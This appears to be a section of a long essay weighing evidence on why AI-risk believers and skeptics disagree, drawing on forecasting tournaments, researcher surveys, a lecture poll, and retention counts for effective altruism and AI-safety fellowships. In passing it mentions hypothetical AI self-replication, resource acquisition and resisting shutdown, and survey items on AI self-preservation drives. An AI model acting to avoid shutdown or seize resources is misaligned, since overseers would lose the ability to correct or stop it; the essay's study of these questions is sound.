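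One explanation for the stalemate is that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the case for AI risk before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, wasn't enough. But some believers were also out of practice at debating skeptics. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that after so much time on LessWrong he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, and so was unprepared to argue with them. Enke found the same lapse in the laboratory, and here it made a believer less persuasive.

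FRI then ran a smaller and more intensive study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants took part in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

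FRI asked everyone to spend three to ten hours a week on the project for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might transform the world soon, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view.

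The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
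| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell.

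Even the five-point change may have had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because society was taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group that simply followed the news for two months, so it can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of events. Field's survey assigned readings to its participants at random, so it can better separate the effect of the readings from the effect of events.

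Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate very well. At the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and their lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, and the skeptics knew that their opponents thought nobody had worked out how to align a powerful AI. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without seeing its force. But 80 hours is far more attention than most people give an argument before rejecting it, so this is fairly good evidence against the idea that well-informed skeptics would change their minds if they heard the whole case.

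This is much weaker evidence about people in general. FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so neither side was a random sample. The skeptics had already spent months in a tournament with people who were worried about AI, and a superforecaster who was persuaded there probably wouldn't have qualified for the second study. Others had recommended the concerned participants as good advocates for their view. Both groups were therefore likely to be unusually hard to persuade. The same reading might have shifted the views of a random sample of educated adults much more, in either direction.

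Payment kept the skeptics listening, as Trammell's imagined test requires, but it rewarded their time rather than their accuracy, because nobody will know the answer for decades. Enke's participants, by contrast, could lose money by ignoring information they hadn't seen.

Stubbornness also appears in disputes outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scientists who had worked with opponents reported whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

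### Cruxes that explained little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. The organizers wanted questions that would be settled by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn who was right. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them, and examined four in depth.

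Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change people's forecasts, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. A question scores poorly if the answer that would transform everyone's views is very unlikely. Their example of a good crux involves a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. At least half of the participants in each group had a question roughly as informative as this one, which is only 5 to 10% as useful as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

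The question that would most narrow the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics wanted demonstrations instead of theory, so a "yes" would worry them, while the concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. But learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

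The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' top questions were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not change the other side's mind. The near-term economic effects of AI and many measures of its progress were poor cruxes, though people often argue about them.

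So most of the disagreement lay elsewhere, and less of it than an outsider might expect was about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

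The skeptics mainly doubted the later premises of the basic case. They saw little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and they thought people would probably solve alignment or keep control in some other way. They also thought extinction would require too many things to go wrong too quickly. Because these skeptics had engaged with the argument beyond its first premise, their objections are a useful check on what might be missing from a filtered debate. However, the concerned participants could already recite these objections, which suggests that at least the headline versions reach people inside the community.

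Part of the disagreement also came from the question's wording. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count as a catastrophe in the basic case but not in this study. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%. The gap was still huge, so the skeptics' forecasts weren't low just because they expected a few people to survive. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%.

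Several of FRI's skeptics, then, mainly dispute the size of the risk. One thought that even a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. Some of the skeptics might count as worried by the standards of the wider public.

More fundamentally, the two groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future. This fits the previous section's division of listeners into receptive and resistant halves, though the study can't show which way of reasoning works better here.

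For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought people would treat such a change mainly as a sign of surprising new evidence. This sensible inference works badly in a group that people leave when they stop believing. If doubters lose touch with the group, the remaining members will rarely see a peer change her mind, and they will take that as a reason to keep their own views. One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, accused the other side of spending "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Superforecasters who mostly talk to other superforecasters could have the same problem.

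### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, though the 2100 question can't be settled for a long time. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school mathematicians, in 2035. The experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and about five years earlier than the experts did.

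They may have done no better on other measures. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, mentions a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. It reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the benchmark results that actually occurred. That figure needs checking against the original study, but it is consistent with the Olympiad forecast.

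This should make the skeptics somewhat less credible. Their record on world events was a large part of the reason to listen to them, but their sense that the world changes slowly misled them about AI. Their late dates for AI dominance should also be less convincing, since a forecaster who is ten years off about a contest expected within thirteen years may be further off about events centuries away.

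It does much less to settle the argument over catastrophe. The experts were also surprised by the speed of progress, and the two groups in the later study already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. A skeptic could come to expect it decades sooner and still think that AI systems won't seek power, or that people will stop the ones that do.

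## Surveys: how the views of those who join differ from those who do not

The audience at a public lecture is a better guide to who normally turns up to hear the case for AI risk than FRI's participants, who were hand-picked. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought.

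Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at about 50%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023, and the median answer was 5%. Attending a lecture falls far short of joining the AI safety community, but it is an early step toward it, and most attendees seem to have been worried already.

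### How much of the gap is real

Some of this tenfold gap comes from the wording. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", whereas the researchers could allow for governments stepping in. Someone who expects regulation to work could answer 50% to one question and 5% to the other. The researchers could also type any number, while the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%. The middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no idea. AI also improved a great deal in the two and a half years between the surveys.

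Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a better comparison because earlier polls used identical wording, so wording can't explain a gap in the answers. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed (all but about six of the 89 people in the analysis), compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Those polls are old too, and the Harvard one sampled very few undergraduates.

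The lecture attracted people who disagreed about the size of the danger, but very few who thought it unimportant. About 43% put the risk of disaster below 40%.

### What safety researchers believe that others don't

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared AI safety researchers with people who had not joined the field. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and about 10% responded. The 111 respondents included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the study. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

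| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

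The safety researchers' averages seem to come from fewer than ten people. Ten whole-number answers can't average 1.57, but seven can, and all the safety averages that Field published fit a group of seven. At most one of those seven could have agreed that the risks are overstated. The 1.7-point gap between them and the academics is too large for one unusual respondent to explain, but seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent a field of more than a thousand.

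The smallest gap in the table is on the statement closest to the power-seeking premise. Safety researchers were about a third of a point more inclined than academics to expect drives for self-preservation and control, and one person changing an answer by two points would remove most of that difference. The groups disagreed far more about whether existing methods could lead to AGI and whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. If Field's few safety researchers are typical, people who doubt that these methods can lead to AGI, or that AI could resist being shut down, are the most likely to be missing from the community. The answers about existing methods are probably out of date, since Field published them in January 2025.

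A much larger sample suggests that researchers doubt the power-seeking premise more than other premises. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. Safety researchers might share some of that doubt and work in the field anyway.

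### Persuasion or sorting

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it. The paper's familiarity table contradicts this: 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% are the people who knew it well or fairly well.

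People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggested that some skepticism stems from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. By contrast, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

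Field's correlation of −0.23 is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The handful of safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. If they were two standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else (an invented figure), and familiarity made no difference to answers within either group, adding seven of them to about eighty others would still produce a correlation of about −0.21. Familiarity also had almost no connection with whether people thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

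Even a strong correlation would fit two explanations. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 30 have read the safety literature. Of those 30, 18 are worried, as are 21 of the other 70. Perhaps 9 of the 30 readers were worried at first, the same proportion as among the others, and reading persuaded another 9. Or perhaps 39 of the researchers were worried from the start, 18 of them then read the literature because it interested them, and nobody changed their mind. Field would get identical answers in both cases. A single survey records what people know and believe on one day, so it can't show which came first.

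If reading the arguments persuades people, many outsiders would come to agree with the community once they knew them, so the community loses little by not having these outsiders as critics. But if people choose to read because they are already worried, those who are not worried may have good objections that outreach would not remove.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help to separate them. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned by computer. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and two were warnings about future technology by Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading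 took less than five minutes. The experiment is therefore evidence against instant conversions, but it can't show what months of study would do.

Kestin and Soares found larger changes after the Harvard event, which included a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation and audience questions. The table groups attendees by how much they had heard about AI risk before the event and leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

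| Previous exposure | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Most respondents (61%) gave the same estimate before and after the event, and the average rose by only about six points. The median rose from 50% to 70% because the middle respondent moved up one answer range, so it overstates how persuasive the event was.

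These figures also leave out many attendees. Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across the two surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and 24 only the second. Some of the 40 may have left early because the talk annoyed them. If none of the 40 had raised their estimates, the share who did would drop from 33% to about 22%.

Both authors had also been on stage, Soares as the speaker, with a book to promote, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, as the moderator who put counterarguments to him. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt obliged to report more worry after an hour with a speaker who believes that everyone will die. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

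People who had heard a lot about AI risk arrived with much the same estimates as people who had heard little. This result is more useful for telling persuasion from sorting, because if learning the arguments generally made people more worried, the well-read attendees should have arrived with higher estimates. It counts against the persuasion explanation but doesn't refute it, because the audience had selected itself. A newcomer probably has to be unusually worried to spend an evening on a book with that title, whereas someone who knows the subject might attend out of professional interest or to argue. Kestin and Soares also asked about previous exposure only after the event, and an hour of new material might make people underestimate how much they had known before.

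The newcomers whose views shifted so readily started at around 50%, whereas FRI's skeptics started near zero and hardly moved. The simplest explanation is that the arguments strengthen the concern of people who already find them plausible and have much less effect on others. If so, both sorting and persuasion shape insiders' views, since the people who join are already more open to persuasion.

### More engaged, more worried

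Surveys of effective altruists show a similar pattern over a longer period. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes the 2024 EA Survey and calls engagement with the movement "by far the strongest predictor" of people's priorities. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement higher, while the less engaged cared more about climate change, global health and poverty.

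*EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, based on an earlier edition of the survey, reports this gap for longtermist causes in general, which are concerned mainly with the far future and include AI risk. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest priority only to a longtermist cause, compared with 26% of less engaged respondents.

AE Studio found that effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, but in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic pointed to 2022 data in which highly engaged people favored AI risk. The questions also differed, since AE Studio asked how promising each cause was and the EA Survey asked how many resources each should get. A person can think every cause is promising and still want most of the resources to go to one of them.

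In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes since joining effective altruism, and 54% of those who switched, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved toward the long-term future and catastrophic risks. But the survey reached only people who were still involved enough to answer it. It would miss someone who joined because of AI risk, stopped believing in it and left, but would probably count someone who came to prioritize AI risk after joining.

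The link between engagement and concern about AI could also reflect opportunities more than beliefs. AI safety offers effective altruists jobs, fellowships and conferences, and people who take these up will call themselves highly engaged. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities may hold her views just as firmly but have less reason to go to meetings.

### When a fellowship checks applicants' views

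Programs also select among the people who want to join, and at least one has assessed what applicants believe. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. It asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis, compares those scores with mentors' choices. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. At those rates, about 34% of the people shortlisted came from the top fifth and about 9% from the bottom fifth.

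The score measures how people rank the risks, not how likely they think each one is. An applicant who found all the risks far-fetched could still score well by guessing the expected order, and one who was very afraid of a risk near the bottom of the list would score badly. So MATS was favoring people who shared its priorities, which overlaps only partly with favoring people who believe the risks are real.

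It also isn't clear that the ranking itself affected who was selected. Most of the difference arose before mentors reviewed anyone, when MATS was narrowing the pool largely on research and technical skills. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that, among finalists, adding the risk-ranking score to the skills score did not clearly improve predictions of who would be shortlisted. Applicants who matched the reference order may simply have been better prepared.

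Still, MATS cares about motives. Its analysts say the question helps find people working on AI safety "for the right reasons" and recommend keeping it as a low-effort screen. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, reviewers scored some earlier cohorts on "AI safety motivation", and mentors later rated fellows on "mission alignment". A program that trains people for a cause has good reason to want fellows who believe in it. But a talented skeptic who wanted to test the power-seeking premise might look poorly motivated on such a form, and would be one of the most useful people to admit.

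### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

The 5% median from AI researchers, which makes the Harvard audience look worried by comparison, may also be skewed by who chose to reply. AI Impacts sent the 2023 survey to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median is below 5% and the gap between researchers and the Harvard audience is even wider.

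Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes three researchers who had doubts about taking part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation only because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected the survey would overrepresent junior people and people eager to be heard.

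Grace answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These researchers were unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk.

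This last point is strong evidence that enthusiasts didn't inflate the result, but weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and refuse to answer because they reject the questions. They are missing from every subgroup, so comparing subgroups can't reveal their absence.

AI Impacts estimates that only about 15% of people who looked at the survey questions left without answering any. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If everyone who left had instead given an answer below 5%, that figure would fall to about 49%.

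The people who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty. If researchers who see at least a 5% risk were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be about 41% instead of 58%. If they were only 1.4 times as likely, it would be about half. A modest bias could therefore overturn the claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk, but the bias would have to be much larger for hardly any researchers to be worried. Some known biases would also make the survey understate concern. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk.

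The same uncertainty applies to newer surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, which again drew on researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had more respondents than the 2023 edition but a response rate of only 4%.

Urging non-respondents to take part in surveys has so far revealed little about their views. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of the field, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They sent personal emails urging 28 of the other non-respondents to take part, and three did. None of the three expected human-level AI later than the average respondent, but three people are too few to indicate the views of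 the 25 who still refused or ignored the request.

Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 and checking whether their answers differ. That would be a good test of whether busy people like Mitchell think differently from those who reply. Higher pay would be less likely to win over someone like Dietterich, who objected to the questions.

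## Follow-up counts: how many people leave, and whether doubters leave first

Surveys of a community's members miss nearly everyone who has left it. To count them, someone has to take a list of members from years ago and find out what became of each one. Effective altruists did this several times between 2018 and 2021, with results ranging from almost nobody leaving in six years to 85% disappearing in three. The counts for AI safety are more recent, but they leave out so many people that they barely narrow down the true figure.

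### Departures from effective altruism

In 2020 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, went through the 69 names on the attendance list of a 2014 retreat with colleagues. They counted a person as still involved if she was doing something at least as demanding as keeping a pledge to give away 10% of her income. After six years, about ten people had dropped out, including only one of the 24 speakers. None of the 14 staff had.

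Todd compared this with several other estimates, some of which are in the table. The email figure is from Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, and the last row is from a 2021 count by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

| Group | Period | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers at the 2014 retreat | 6 years | 1 of 24 |
| Everyone else at the retreat | 6 years | about 9 of 45 |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 9 years | 3 of 17 |
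| People giving about 10% of their income | 5 years | 14 of 22 |
| EA Survey respondents, by year of joining | 4 years | about 40% |
| EA Survey respondents, by email address | 3 years | about 85% |
| Employees of effective altruist organizations | about 1 year | 6 of 129 |

The two highest percentages from the EA Survey depend heavily on the method. Hurford first looked for the same email address in successive surveys. Only 15% of the people who gave an address in 2015 gave the same one in 2018, but many of the others had probably changed their address, left the box blank or skipped a survey.

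His second method compared totals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, but only 885 of those who took it in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that about 41% had left. Hurford trusted this method more, though it works only if members are equally likely to answer in both years. Suppose there were 3,000 members in 2014 and half of them answered. If only 40% of the remaining members answered in 2018, the 885 would represent about 2,200 people, and the true loss would be 26% instead of 41%.

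Automatic matching can greatly overstate how many people leave. West started with 129 people who had told a 2020 conference that they worked for an effective altruist organization, and searched for them in later records of events, forum visits, surveys and donations. The search found 70% of them, which suggested a loss of 30% in a year. He then looked up the other 39 himself and found that only six had left, a loss of about 5%. Of the rest, 29 were still involved, three had never been employees, and one was untraceable.

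The counts also depend on what qualifies as leaving. The 10% donors in the table had stopped giving at that level, but they may not have turned against the movement. In another group of 16 people who gave half their income or did something equivalent, seven had cut back after five years, but about two had stopped altogether.

Most of the remaining variation comes from how involved people were at the start. Todd guessed that over five years, about 10% of the most committed and socially connected members would become less involved, as would 20% of the 2,000 or so most engaged members and 40% of people who had signed the giving pledge but did little else. Twenty percent over five years is a little over 4% a year, close to West's result.

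We can learn very little about doubt from these numbers. Todd didn't try to judge why people left, and he counted people as dropouts only if they stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers high-impact. Someone who decided that AI risk was nonsense and went to work on malaria would count as retained, as would someone who cut all ties with effective altruism to work full-time on AI safety.

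Departures can still change the mix of views even when nobody leaves because of AI. Suppose a group has 100 highly engaged members and 100 less engaged ones, and that 47% of the highly engaged and 26% of the less engaged put only longtermist causes first, as in the earlier EA Survey. Overall, 36.5% hold that view. If 10% of the highly engaged and 40% of the less engaged then left, whatever they thought about AI, the share would rise slightly, to about 39%.

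### The FTX collapse as a test

Todd warned that his figures might be too low because effective altruism had never been through a major scandal. The first came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Yudkowsky described evaporative cooling with this kind of shock in mind, so the people who stayed should have been more committed on average. Nobody measured commitment directly, but Rethink Priorities had been asking people to rate their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10.

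Average satisfaction was 6.99 in December 2022, soon after the collapse, and 6.77 in the winter of 2023–24. Among people whom Rethink Priorities could match across both surveys, it fell by about 0.4 points. Departures cannot explain that fall, since these were the same people. The members who remained became less happy in the first year, and any rise in the average from unhappy members leaving was too small to offset this.

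By the 2024 EA Survey the average was 7.11, close to the 7.16 in the 2022 edition. This recovery might be partly due to unhappy members leaving, but members may also have become less upset over time. Newcomers also raised the average, as those who joined in 2024 gave a mean of 7.55. The winter survey recruited people differently from the main EA Survey, so some of the rise may not be real.

The first half of Yudkowsky's account, that the unhappy withdraw first, has better evidence. In the winter survey of 398 people, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said more engaged. About 7% had stopped taking part in online effective altruist spaces, and 4% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects. Most of these kinds of withdrawal were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. The true numbers are probably higher, because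 people who have left the movement are unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

But few of these people were clearly unhappy about the case for AI risk. Of the 304 who explained their dissatisfaction, 22% named the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leadership, 19% problems of diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals, and 16% excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Some of that 16% may have rejected a premise of the case for AI risk, while others may have accepted the whole case but wanted more money for global health.

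A much larger group, about 31%, said they still promoted the movement's projects or ideas but no longer referred to "EA". This was common among satisfied members too.

### Unhappy veterans

David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who have been in effective altruism longer tend to be less satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with dissatisfied people leaving first. Older cohorts have had more time to lose their unhappy members, so if departures were the main influence on average satisfaction, the veterans who remain should be the happiest. In the 2024 survey, satisfaction averaged 6.25 among people who had joined before 2010 and 7.55 among newcomers.

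Moss also cautioned that the earliest members might always have been harder to please, which annual surveys can't easily rule out unless they follow the same people. Unhappy members may also leave first, but more slowly than the remaining members become unhappy. His original observation is good evidence that departures aren't the main influence on satisfaction, but weaker evidence that they have no influence.

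Satisfaction with the movement is also a poor measure of belief in AI risk, since a person can be angry at its leaders and still expect AI to kill everyone. In the 2024 survey, though, people who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied. If dissatisfaction drove people out, one would expect those who gave AI risk a low priority to be more likely to plan to leave.

The survey asked how likely people were to still be involved in three years, and 86% thought they probably would be. The answers hardly varied with the priority people gave to AI risk, though those who gave it the lowest priority were slightly less likely to expect to stay. So were people who gave climate change a high priority.

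This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether doubters leave first, and it gives little support to the idea. But it measured the plans of people who were still there, and the most determined doubters may already have left. The result also may not apply to AI safety. An effective altruist who loses interest in AI can switch to malaria or factory farming without leaving the movement, whereas someone at an AI safety nonprofit who loses interest has to find another job.

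### Tracing AI safety fellows

The largest follow-up in AI safety covers fellowships, the short training programs through which many researchers enter the field. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety.

Clay found them through LinkedIn, so he could include only people who mentioned their fellowship there. He estimated that they made up between a third and a half of all alumni. If he found half, then those he found working in AI safety were 40% of all alumni. The half he didn't find could all have left the field or all stayed in it, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If he found only a third, it could be anywhere from 27% to 93%.

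Neither extreme is plausible, but there is reason to expect that the missing alumni left more often than the others. Clay found 218 profiles from MATS, an alignment training program that had had 446 fellows. A commenter thought that people who had moved to other fields would be less likely to list a fellowship their new employers wouldn't recognize. Senior researchers might also remove it to avoid messages from strangers, though the commenter thought this was less common. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the others to be in AI safety, the share for everyone would be between 53% and 60%.

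The 80% figure is uncertain. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counts as AI safety work, and called it directional. The dataset also includes people who were still doing a fellowship and could hardly have left yet.

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an invitation to prospective fellows, gives the same figure of about 80% for that program's alumni. The program has an interest in reporting a high number, but the agreement between the two counts is mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if both counts didn't depend on finding the people who had left.

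MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, equal to about 28% of those 446 fellows. Its analysts warned that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful. Even if all the respondents had been working in AI safety, the share among all 446 fellows could be anywhere from about 28% to 100%.

The published results are also inconsistent. The text says that 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, but the table's figures average about 95%. The same table lists about 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At least three-quarters of respondents would have to be in both categories, which is hard to believe if each person has one employer. The columns probably measure something other than current jobs, so they don't help estimate how many people left.

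### Reasons other than doubt

Even a complete count would not show how many of the people who left had stopped believing in the danger. The job market alone could account for many departures. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Even if the field doubled within a year, it couldn't employ them all.

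Organizations are also short of experienced researchers to supervise beginners, so they prefer people who can already work independently. About 11% of the fellows in Clay's dataset later did another fellowship. Some wanted more training, but others may have been waiting for a job. A fellow who gives up after the second program and returns to ordinary software work may be as worried about AI as before.

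Burnout is another common reason people leave. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written by a participant in a residency for people building up the field, cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents volunteered for the survey and not all of them worked on AI, so the figures don't measure the burnout rate in AI safety, but they make it likely that exhaustion leads some people to leave.

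Burnout may also remove believers faster than doubters. A senior program manager suggested to the writer that people in AI safety burn out even without working the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to justify stopping. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can stop for the day without feeling guilty. If this is right, some departures make the remaining group more skeptical, the opposite of evaporative cooling. But this is only a hypothesis, and doubters might also burn out from doing work that seems pointless.

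Other people leave because of a bad manager, a role that doesn't suit them, or a partner who doesn't want to move to San Francisco. Hurford thought most departures from effective altruism had similarly mundane causes, such as graduating, having children or finding new interests. He had once identified strongly with the atheist movement and drifted away. His beliefs changed somewhat, but the change he described was that he no longer thought it important to reduce the influence of religion. Someone could likewise lose interest in AI safety without rejecting any premise of the case for it.

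Where people go to work doesn't reliably show what they believe either. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies but not on their safety teams. Some may have decided the danger was overblown, while others may have wanted the salary or hoped to have influence from inside.

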